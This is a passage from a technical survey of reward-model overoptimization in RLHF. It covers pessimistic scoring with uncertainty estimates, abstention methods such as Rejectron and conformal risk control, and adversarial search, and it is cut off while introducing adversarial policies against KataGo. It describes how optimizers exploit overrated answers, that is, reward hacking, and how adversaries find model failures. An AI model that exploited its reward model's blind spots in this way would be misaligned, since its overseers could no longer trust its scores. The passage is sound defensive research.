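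The interval guarantee in this method requires new answers to be statistically interchangeable with the held-out ones, which come from the training distribution, and optimization breaks that condition. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), another distributional design, tests its uncertainty separately on inconsistent labels and on unfamiliar data, and reports detecting both better than earlier methods. With the uncertainty subtracted from the reward, reinforcement learning ran for more steps before test performance eventually declined.

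Finally, a developer can estimate uncertainty from the errors of a network trained on typical answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a smaller network to predict the output of a frozen hidden layer of the reward model on ordinary answers from the policy, which requires no labels. The smaller network predicts badly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so its squared prediction error serves as the uncertainty.

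*RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ensemble and Bayesian designs and found that performance depended most on the size and initialization of the underlying model, more than on the choice of estimator. Most earlier work started from generic language models, and the comparison suggests that starting from models already tuned for scoring answers would have worked better.

### Scoring answers pessimistically

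The optimizer still has to use the uncertainty estimate. The simplest form of pessimism replaces the score r̂ with r̂ − λu, where u is the uncertainty and λ sets how much it counts. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests two versions for ensembles. One subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean score, and the other takes the lowest score that any member gives.

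| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.5, 1.0, 3.5, 4.0, 5.0 | 2.8 | 3.06 | 1.27 | 0.5 |

Averaging the models selects B, while both pessimistic rules select A.

If the uncertainty is always at least as large as the error, pessimism comes with a guarantee. Let r\* be the true reward, and let ŷ be the candidate with the highest r̂ − u. Then for every other candidate y,

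$$r^*(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat y) - u(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(y) - u(y) \;\ge\; r^*(y) - 2u(y).$$

The first and last steps use the assumption about the error, and the middle one holds because ŷ has the highest pessimistic score. The chosen answer is therefore at most 2u(y) worse than any candidate y, including the best one. The number of candidates does not appear in this bound, and a longer search can only raise the guaranteed minimum r̂(ŷ) − u(ŷ), while ordinary best-of-n has no comparable guarantee.

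It is less obvious how large the penalty should be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it by imagining an adversary who may replace the distribution p of plausible rewards with a worse one, but pays τ for each nat of KL divergence from p. The adversary's best choice leaves an effective reward of

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right].$$

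When changes are heavily penalized (large τ), this approaches the mean, and when they are barely penalized, it approaches the lowest score. For a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. Coste and colleagues' rules are therefore all special cases. With τ = 1, answer B gets 1.58, compared with 1.27 from the variance formula. With τ = 0.25, the exact value is 0.87, but the variance formula gives −3.3, far below all five models' scores. Strong variance penalties can therefore be harsher than the evidence justifies. They are also imprecise, since the variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71%.

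### Testing the penalty in best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with ensembles. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences supplied the true reward. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They also ran a version with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human judges.

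With 44-million-parameter proxies and up to 12,500 candidates, the two pessimistic rules showed no overoptimization in best-of-n. The final gold reward was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Averaging the five models also helped, but with noisy labels the gold reward eventually fell. In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty of 0.2, which did noticeably reduce performance. Using the models' uncertainty could therefore let developers rely much less on limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point.

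Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether uncertainty rises where the scores go wrong. They ran reinforcement learning against a 7-billion-parameter proxy reward model on dialogue and summarization, and every ten steps compared the policy's proxy rewards with those from a 13-billion-parameter gold model. Their last-layer uncertainty estimate grew as the gap between the two rewards grew. An ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models tracked the gap about as well but required much more computation. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked it much less well. On summarization, that ensemble's disagreement was negatively correlated with the gap, so disagreement among weak models is evidently not a dependable warning.

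They then trained reward models on real human preferences and judged the resulting policies with a combination of GPT-4 and human labelling. Subtracting the last-layer uncertainty from each answer's reward beat ordinary reinforcement learning in 50% of summarization comparisons and lost in 30%. In dialogue it won 33.5% and lost 27%.

Their main method, AdvPO, is less pessimistic than penalizing each answer separately. Separate penalties amount to assuming a different worst-case reward function for every answer, although only one set of weights can be the true one. AdvPO looks for the single set of plausible weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. If g is the average e of the policy's answers minus the average e of a set of acceptable reference answers, the penalty is $b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$. Errors that point in different directions for different answers partly cancel in g.

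AdvPO won 75% of summarization comparisons against ordinary reinforcement learning and lost 18%, but much of that margin came from the reference answers. Against ordinary reinforcement learning with the same references, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39%, which better measures what the uncertainty contributed. In dialogue, it won 35.5% and lost 25% against the same baseline.

The idea also works outside language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combined ensemble disagreement with annotator variability in simple decision tasks and simulated robot control, and cut reward hacking incidents by up to 93.6% compared with nine baselines.

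### Keeping the policy where the reward data give support

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy, but the reward model is reliable near its own training data, which may cover a different region. The policy might be able to move far in some directions without leaving that region, and hardly at all in others. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore model the region directly.

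Their reward model has two outputs. One scores the answer, and the other gives the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), based on the reward model's training answers. A token is unsupported if its probability in context is zero, and an answer is unsupported if it contains any such token. These networks never output a probability of exactly zero, so an implementation has to choose a cutoff.

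The researchers tested whether support predicts reliability by pairing each answer collected during reinforcement learning with the initial model's answer to the same prompt. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers, about the same as on ordinary test data, but on 58.1% of pairs with unsupported answers, not far above chance. The share of unsupported answers grew as training went on.

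Dai and colleagues' algorithm, BSPO, changes the value function, which estimates how much reward the policy can still expect from a given point in an answer. It assigns unsupported tokens the lowest possible value, so the policy learns to avoid them. For a policy that stays within the support, BSPO leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged, whereas an ensemble penalty also lowers some correct scores. They prove that under ideal conditions the policy improves steadily until it is the best one within the support.

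The BSPO experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter policy. Gold reward rose throughout training with all three proxies, while most of the alternatives, including ensembles of four reward models, overoptimized. BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had begun to decline. This is good evidence that distance from the reference policy is a poor measure of distance from the data. Support does not guarantee accuracy, however, since the proxy still ordered about a quarter of the supported pairs wrongly.

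### Why pessimism helps when data are thin

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain mathematically how a reward model with a small average error can mislead an optimizer badly. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the reference policy, and measure how strongly another policy π concentrates on answers that the reference policy rarely gives by

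$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

C is 1 if the two policies are identical. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on π's answers is at most $\sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1. A policy that always picks from a particular 1% of the reference policy's answers has C = 100, so its average error can be as large as 1, the full range of the reward. This would happen if all of the reward model's error were in that 1%, where few training examples would have exposed it.

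It follows that π's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus $\sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon$. An optimizer that maximizes this lower bound is pessimistic in proportion to how thin the data are, even though nobody has estimated the uncertainty of any single answer. Since $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon \le \tfrac12(\eta C + \varepsilon^2/\eta)$ for any positive η, it is enough to maximize proxy reward minus ηC/2. The solution is

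$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\cdot\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-c}{\eta}\right),$$

with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose four equally likely answers have proxy rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. With η = 0.5, c is 0.13, and the rule picks them with probabilities of 0%, 18%, 38% and 43%. With η = 0.05, it picks only the last two, with probabilities of 25% and 75%. Best-of-n with many candidates would almost always pick the last, however small its lead.

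The rule multiplies an answer's probability by at most 1 + 1/η when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, an overrated answer that the reference policy gives once in 1,000 times is therefore chosen at most about 1.1% of the time, however many candidates there are. In the toy system, best-of-n with 1,000 candidates chose such an answer 63% of the time.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a sampling procedure called InferenceTimePessimism. It draws n answers to estimate c, then goes through them and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight in the formula. They prove that no method can guarantee a loss smaller than about $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ relative to a target policy with concentration C, and that theirs achieves this rate. Best-of-n can do no better than about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ in the worst case, even with the ideal n. Leaving constants aside, an error of 0.001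 then leads to a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.001. This happens because a larger n makes it likelier that the candidates include a good answer, but also that they include an overrated one. InferenceTimePessimism uses η to control the risk from overrated answers separately.

The practical gain was smaller than one might expect from the theory. With 8,192 candidates and a weak reward model, best-of-n lowered a small model's accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems by 5.6% relative to random answers, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also used the best η for each case but did not tune n. Huang and colleagues point out that, under their theory, a well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal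 on tasks where answers are either right or wrong. The ideal η depends on ε and C, which a developer usually does not know.

### Penalizing one atypical answer at a time

Huang and colleagues' rule restrains all rare answers equally, even excellent ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes the rule as too conservative for this reason and uses the error model described above to subtract a separate penalty from each answer's reward.

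The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter policy and up to 512 candidates. The researchers trained the error model only on answers to GSM8K training problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives each rule's peak accuracy and its accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
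|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the combination beat the reward model's best result and lost only 1.5 points by the end of the search. For example, on a word problem about laundry, the reward model ranked a long, step-by-step, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the requested format from 976th to first.

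The penalty detects answers that look unlike the policy's usual ones, whether or not they are wrong. Here, the overrated answers happened to stand out because they were wordy and ignored the required format. On the two harder sets, the best rule was to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical answer. The penalty was useful there because the reward model's scores made the choice of answer worse, and subtracting the penalty partly offset that harm.

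The choice of features greatly affected the results. Final accuracy on GSM8K was at most 74.9% when the error model predicted the output of a random network, as in the exploration methods that inspired this one, compared with 81.0% when it used the reward model's own features at the same penalty weight. A larger error model with about half the prediction error gave somewhat worse selections, probably because it also predicted well on unfamiliar answers. A developer can't tune such a detector just by making it more accurate on typical data.

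### Where the score is wrong, the uncertainty must be high

The case for pessimism depends on the reward model's uncertainty being high wherever it badly overrates an answer that the optimizer can reach. An optimizer that maximizes r̂ − λu looks for answers with a high score and low uncertainty, so a long search will find the rare overrated answer with a small u.

The condition is plausible for errors that come from missing data. In the experiments above, four quite different signals restrained the optimizer without anyone first listing the reward model's flaws. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining reward models mitigates reward hacking. Even an imperfect signal can help, because it only has to lower the overrated answers below some good ones.

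Existing theory does not establish the condition for real reward models. Zhang and colleagues use their uncertainty estimate to bound the error, but they assume an infinitely wide network and drop a constant term that does not depend on the answer. Their method also can't distinguish an exploit from a good answer with the same summary vector e, because both get the same score and the same low uncertainty. Ensembles miss errors that their members share.

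Consistently wrong labels are even harder to handle. If human judges reliably prefer confident false answers to hesitant true ones, the data are neither noisy nor missing, and collecting more of them lowers the uncertainty that every estimator in this section assigns to the wrong score.

Pessimism also only ranks the available candidates. Dai and colleagues note that an unfamiliar prompt may have no answer within the region the reward data cover. A pessimistic rule would still return the least doubtful candidate, though giving no answer might be better.

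## Abstaining outside the region where errors are controlled

In selective prediction, a model may decline to answer. Its developer only has to show that errors are rare where the model answers, and pass the remaining cases to a person or a slower system. She doesn't need to describe the reliability boundary or predict how far a search can safely go. Under some assumptions, this approach works even if an adversary picks the cases after studying the model.

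### When to decline

Chi-Keung Chow derived the optimal abstention rule in 1957, in work on character recognition. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and c for declining. If the most likely answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty for giving it is 1 − p. The model should therefore answer only when p is greater than 1 − c.

If the penalty is 0.2 for abstaining and 1 for a wrong answer, for example, the model should answer when it is more than 80% likely to be right. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the exact probability doesn't matter, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. With two possible answers, abstaining is pointless if its penalty is 0.5 or more, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

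Chow's rule still requires knowing whether the true probability is above or below 80%, and a model's stated confidence can be wrong about that. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that these probabilities are impossible to know exactly in practice. Developers therefore often use confidence only to rank answers and choose the cutoff with labelled data.

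### Trading coverage for accuracy

Lowering the confidence threshold raises the model's coverage and usually also its selective risk, the error rate on the cases it answers. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets three wrong, those ranked sixth, ninth and tenth by confidence. Its selective risk is 0% at 50% coverage, 17% at 60%, 12.5% at 80% and 30% at full coverage. A better ranking would put all three errors last and lower the curve.

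A single point on the curve doesn't show how well a model abstains. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it also answers only about 5% correctly, compared with 72%. The second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Comparing the models fairly requires measuring their selective risk at equal coverage.

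They used this comparison to study two ways of making language models abstain. One trains the model to decline, and the other trains it only to answer accurately, then applies a threshold to a separate confidence score. On three models and three sets of factual questions, the second approach had a selective risk 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower, on average, than three abstention-training methods. The best of those methods succeeded mainly because it improved the model's answers. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, but a score based on how much sampled answers differ in meaning did just as well without any training. A separate score also lets the developer move the threshold later, which she must do to get a guarantee.

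### Setting the threshold on held-out cases

Suppose a developer fixes a threshold, then runs the model on labelled cases it has not trained on. The model accepts 1,000 of them and gets 20 of those wrong. The observed selective risk is 2%, but the true risk may be higher. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the highest error rate at which 20 or fewer errors would still have a 5% chance of occurring. Here it is about 2.9%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true selective risk is no higher than that. Hoeffding's inequality gives a cruder bound of 5.9%.

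This bound holds only for a threshold fixed in advance. If she tries many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, she favours thresholds whose samples happened to contain few errors, which is the winner's curse again. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the thresholds. With 100 thresholds, the bound for 20 errors in 1,000 rises to about 3.9%. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a score can rank errors well without certifying the error rate of the selected answers.

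Certifying a very low error rate takes a lot of data. Even if the model makes no errors, the developer needs 29 accepted cases to certify a selective risk of at most 10%, 299 for 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) calibrated thresholds in this way for seven language models. They measured uncertainty by how much ten sampled answers differed in meaning. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B had an error rate of 8.8% when it answered everything. With a target of 5%, it answered 62% of the questions and got 4.0% of those wrong, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. For the weakest model, which had an error rate of 16.9%, the method found no acceptable threshold in 99 of the 100 splits. It then reports that the target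 is unattainable, which is more useful than returning an unjustified threshold. The proof includes the correction for trying many thresholds, but the algorithm they ran omits it, so the proof doesn't strictly cover their results.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control limits the average loss on the next case. For abstention, let the loss be 1 if the model answers and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. A stricter threshold can never increase this loss, which the method requires. If the model makes k errors on n calibration cases, including those it declines in the count n, the developer picks the most permissive threshold for which

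$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next case being an error. If that case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so the chance that the model answers it wrongly is at most α. With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 2%, the threshold may let through at most 19 errors.

This guarantee is weaker than the Clopper–Pearson bound in two ways. It holds on average over possible calibration sets, not with 95% confidence for the set the developer has. It also counts errors as a share of all cases, so if the model declines half of them, a 2% error rate can mean that 4% of its answers are wrong. Some papers also use the name for thresholds set by Clopper–Pearson bounds, including *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues,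 2026).

Both methods assume exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new ones is equally likely. Salem and colleagues tested how quickly the guarantee fails when this isn't true. They calibrated thresholds on school science questions, with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ones and an error limit of 10%. When half of the new questions were hard, a third medium and the rest easy, Qwen3-4B's error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B's in 32%.

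Changing the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning was worse. With the old threshold, 20.3% of Qwen3-4B's answers were wrong. Recalibration reduced this to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

Even with no shift, the models exceeded the budget in 9% to 11% of trials, although the target was at most 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to small calibration sets. They also chose among 100 thresholds without correcting for the choice, which probably explains part of the excess. Chance variation in the test questions would add to it.

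Using separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions prevented the violations for both models when the mix changed. This works for shifts between groups that have already been identified and calibrated. But an optimizer can move into regions without calibration data, and conformal methods need special corrections when the optimizer chooses the inputs.

### A guarantee for arbitrary new cases

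Abstention can still limit errors when the new cases are completely arbitrary, as Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues showed in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). In their framework, PQ learning, the learner receives labelled training examples from a distribution P and unlabelled test examples from another distribution Q. The same unknown rule f determines the correct labels for both, and f belongs to a known class of rules. The learner returns a classifier h and a region S in which it will answer. It has to meet two conditions:

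- On Q, it rarely accepts a case and gets it wrong.
- On P, it rarely rejects a case.

The second condition concerns P because no learner can guarantee that it will accept much of Q. If Q contains only unfamiliar cases, the learner may have to reject all of them. The condition still rules out a learner that always rejects. It also limits the rejection rate on Q to the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of cases.

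Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Train h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rival rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many accepted test examples as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees with h on at most a fraction ε of the test examples, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which h and the rival disagree, and return to step 2.

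Ordinary training is enough for step 2. The developer gives each accepted test example the opposite of h's label and adds n + 1 copies of each of the n training examples with h's labels. A rule that fits this dataset as well as possible will agree with h on every training example and disagree with h on as many of the accepted test examples as it can.

The proof starts from the true rule f, which fits all the training labels and is therefore one of the possible rivals. If h accepted and mislabeled more than ε of the test examples, f would disagree with h on them, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round rejects more than ε of the test examples, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. No round rejects a training example, because h and the rivals agree on all of them. With few rounds and enough training data, the final region therefore also accepts most new cases from P.

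With n labelled and n unlabelled examples, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner wrongly answers at most 2ε of future cases from Q and rejects at most ε of those from P, where

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. For d = 10, δ = 5% and a million examples of each kind, the limits are 6.8% for errors and 3.4% for rejections. Halving the error bound takes about four times as much data in PQ learning, compared with about twice as much in ordinary learning. The researchers also prove that no learner can do substantially better for every class.

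### Why the learner has to see the new cases

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) points out a problem with abstaining wherever the training data leave the label open. Suppose the correct rule marks every number inside one unknown interval as positive, and all 1,000 training numbers are negative. The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training numbers. A learner that abstains in every gap will abstain on almost every new number, even if the training distribution P and the test distribution Q are identical. But if the learner makes predictions in the gaps, an adversary who knows the interval can put every test case inside it.

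The learner can resolve this dilemma by using unlabelled test cases. If 300 of 1,000 test numbers fall in one gap, the learner can reject that gap, which contains only about 0.1% of P. Once no accepted gap contains more than ten test numbers, the learner can label all the numbers in those gaps negative and make at most ten errors, because the interval can lie in only one gap.

Goldwasser and colleagues ran a similar test with handwritten letters. Their simulated adversary found one misread image of each letter and made 3,000 nearly identical copies. SelectiveNet, an abstention method that doesn't use the test images, failed on the copies, although it worked well on capital letters after training on lowercase ones. A simple alternative trained a second classifier to tell test images from training images, and rejected images that clearly belonged to the test set. With a suitable threshold,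 this kept both errors and rejections low in both experiments.

Kalai and Kanade brought Chow's fixed penalty c for abstaining into this setting. Their method chooses abstentions to minimize the worst-case loss over all rules that fit the training labels. The expected loss is at most c times the total variation distance between P and Q, plus 2d log₂(3n)/n. Suppose c is 0.2, and 10% of the test cases lie in a region that the training data miss completely, while the rest follow P. With d = 10 and n = 100,000 training examples, the loss is then at most 0.024, of which 0.02 comes from abstaining on the unfamiliar 10%. This guarantee needs less data than the PQ guarantee because the method does not separately limit rejections on P.

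### Making the computation feasible

Rejectron requires finding the best-fitting rule in a class, which can be computationally infeasible even for simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) makes the task easier by letting the learner reject the whole test set. If the learner accepts, its classifier must be accurate on the test distribution. The learner must accept with high probability when the training and test distributions are the same.

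One of their methods compares the averages of the input features, and of their products up to some order, between the training and test distributions. If any average differs too much, the learner rejects the test set. If they all match, a polynomial fitted to the training data will also predict well on the test data, as long as the class of rules is simple enough. For linear classifiers with normally distributed training inputs and any fixed accuracy, the computing time grows polynomially with the number of features. But for convex sets, Klivans and colleagues prove that every such learner needs exponential time, considerably more than ordinary learning does.

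Rejecting a whole batch is wasteful if only part of it is unfamiliar. PQ learning avoids this by rejecting individual cases. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that a method for accepting or rejecting whole test sets can be turned into one that rejects individual cases.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) also presents a faster PQ learner for training distributions with a known, convenient form. The algorithm first trains a classifier. It then searches, separately among the cases labeled positive and those labeled negative, for a polynomial of the features that is much larger on average in the test data than in the training data. It rejects the cases where the polynomial takes extreme values and repeats the search. Each round of rejection removes a much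 larger share of the test data than of the training data.

The speedup is large for some classes, such as DNF formulas, which are logical rules that combine several "and" conditions with "or". For formulas of size s on uniformly random binary inputs, the exponent of the running time now grows roughly with (log s)², compared with √s for earlier methods. But these results apply to inputs such as random bits and normally distributed numbers, and nobody knows the distribution of a language model's answers in such a simple form.

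### Stopping partway through a task

A model that acts over many steps can also abstain partway through. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a learner that imitates an expert and may stop when its training no longer supports the next action. One example is a self-driving car trained only on dry, sunny roads, which should pull over in a blizzard. The learner has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in the training environment, but only of the situations in the new environment, as with public dashcam footage that doesn't show how the driver steered.

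The learner should rarely stop in the training environment. In the new environment, it should do about as well as the expert until it stops. Running Rejectron separately at each step would work, but the number of recordings needed would grow with the square of the task's length.

Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, instead compares the learner's policy with a small panel of other policies that also fit all the training recordings. The learner continues as long as every panel member would take the same next action, and stops at the first disagreement. To see why a small panel is enough, suppose the expert and K panel members were all drawn at random from the same class of policies. By symmetry, the expert would be the first to disagree with the learner at most one time in K + 1. A panel of 19 would therefore stop the learner in time in at least 95% of cases. A game-theoretic argument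 extends this to any expert in the class. The panel size does not depend on the length of the task, and neither does the number of recordings, as long as the total loss over a run is bounded.

The guarantee covers only the costs incurred before the learner stops, so it is most useful where stopping is safe. Stopping is usually safe for a car that can pull over, but it may not be for a surgical robot.

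### Drawing the boundary after the optimizer has searched

In one version of the guarantee, Goldwasser and colleagues let the adversary choose the test cases with full knowledge of h. An optimizer that searches for a model's mistakes fits this description, so its proposals can serve as the unlabelled test data. The paper does not discuss reward models, but its theorem does not exclude this use. The developer would train the evaluator and freeze it, let the optimizer search against it, run Rejectron on the proposals, and act only on those it does not reject. She would not need to know the boundary in advance, because she would set it after seeing the optimizer's proposals.

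In the toy system where one answer in 1,000 has a hidden flaw, suppose the evaluator only has to classify answers as good or bad. The optimizer picks the best of 1,000 candidates for each of 10,000 prompts, and about 6,300 of the winners have the flaw. If the labelled data included no flawed answers, the evaluator may classify all the flawed winners as good, but a rule that classifies them as bad would fit the labels equally well. If the class contains such a rule, the flaw is easy to find because the optimizer has repeated it so often, and Rejectron has to keep rejecting winners until very few flawed ones are left.

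Rejectron searches for disagreement, so it can expose errors that all the members of an ordinary ensemble share. It can't expose errors in the labels, because every rival must also fit those labels.

The developer also has to finish all selection before the rejection step. With ε = 1%, up to 100 of the 10,000 winners can be both flawed and accepted. If she then acted only on the highest-scoring accepted winner, it could easily be one of those 100. Any further search would need another rejection step on its own results.

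Stronger optimization also weakens the limit on rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if no case is more than Λ times as likely under Q as under P, the rejection rate on Q is at most Λ times the rate on P. Best-of-n makes an answer at most n times as likely as under the reference policy. If the training answers came from that policy and the learner rejects 0.5% of them, it rejects at most 5% of the answers selected from ten candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the bound exceeds 100%, so the learner could reject every selected answer.

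For tasks with many steps, the optimizer's own trial runs cannot replace the unlabelled recordings, because Goel and colleagues' guarantee requires recordings of the expert in the new environment. If the optimizer is supposed to find new ways of doing the task, there may be no expert to record.

### Conditions that are hard to meet

The most demanding assumption is that the true rule belongs to the learner's class. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of the training cases and 1% of the test cases, no learner can guarantee error and rejection rates that are both below 3.5%. If the best rule is wrong on 10% of each, this limit rises to 11%. Random mistakes in the labels do less harm because the learner can compensate with more data.

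If a developer tried to satisfy the assumption by choosing a very flexible class, such as large neural networks, Rejectron would reject nearly everything new, because a flexible enough network can fit every training label and still disagree with h on almost any new case. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) name the lack of any control on overfitting as the most serious practical obstacle to using Rejectron. They add that it handles only two labels and that, because it repeats the training data, each round takes a great deal of computation on large datasets.

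Their own method, the Detectron, trains networks to match the original model on its training data while disagreeing with it on new cases. It then compares this disagreement with how much similar networks can disagree on fresh cases from the training distribution. If they can disagree much more on the new cases, the original model is probably unreliable there. The Detectron detected harmful shifts from as few as ten new cases, but it warns about the whole batch and lacks Rejectron's guarantee for accepted cases.

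A narrow class may not contain the true rule, but a broad one may contain a rival rule for every unfamiliar answer, including the good new answers that the optimizer was meant to find. If the learner rejects nearly everything, the developer can label some of the rejected proposals, which would rule out many of the rivals in the region the optimizer is moving toward.

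## Searching for failures before the optimizer reaches them

An optimizer finds a model's errors by searching for high scores, and a tester can run the same kind of search first. If she optimizes as hard as the optimizer later will, she should find the failures before they do damage. She can then train them away or mark off the region where they occur. This search doesn't depend on the model's signs of uncertainty, and it produces examples that people can inspect.

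Random testing can miss a model's errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on robustness, describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million random points. But its learned boundary was an ellipsoid that crossed one sphere or the other along most of its axes, so some points were still misclassified.

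### Following the gradient

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misclassify it, but that still looks ordinary to people. The usual way to find one is to calculate the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input. For an image, the gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error.

Following the gradient changes a model's output far more than random changes of the same size. For example, a linear model might score a 10,000-pixel image by adding up the pixels' brightness, with each pixel weighted by +0.1 or −0.1. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the score by 0.1, because most of the effects cancel. Using the gradient to choose each pixel's direction moves the score by 10.

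Aleksander Madry and colleagues built this search into training. Their method, adversarial training, looks for the model parameters θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

The inner maximization is the tester's search for the alteration δ, no larger than ε, that causes the greatest loss L on an image x with correct label y. Each step moves δ along the gradient, then shrinks it back to size ε if it has grown too large. The outer minimization is the repair, which adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered images.

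The results on images are encouraging. Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits this way, and the search could then change its answers only with large alterations, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. Guy Gaziv and colleagues trained classifiers of ordinary photographs in the same way, then searched for alterations that changed the classifiers' answers. These alterations also changed the answers of people who saw the images briefly, while random alterations of the same size did not. Repeated search and repair apparently moved the models' boundaries close to human ones. But the essay notes that models trained with Madry's method can still fail against other kinds of search.

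The method also assumes that a slightly altered input keeps its original label, which is true for images but not for most other data. Madry and colleagues could label an altered image of a 9 without asking anyone, because it was still a 9. One commenter on the essay points out that this doesn't work when the optimizer produces situations far from any labelled example. Someone then has to judge each new case, and people make mistakes too.

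### Training an adversary to play Go

Words and game moves don't change in small steps, so gradient search is harder to apply to them. A tester can instead train a second model, an adversary, to find the first one's failures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search before each move is measured in "visits".

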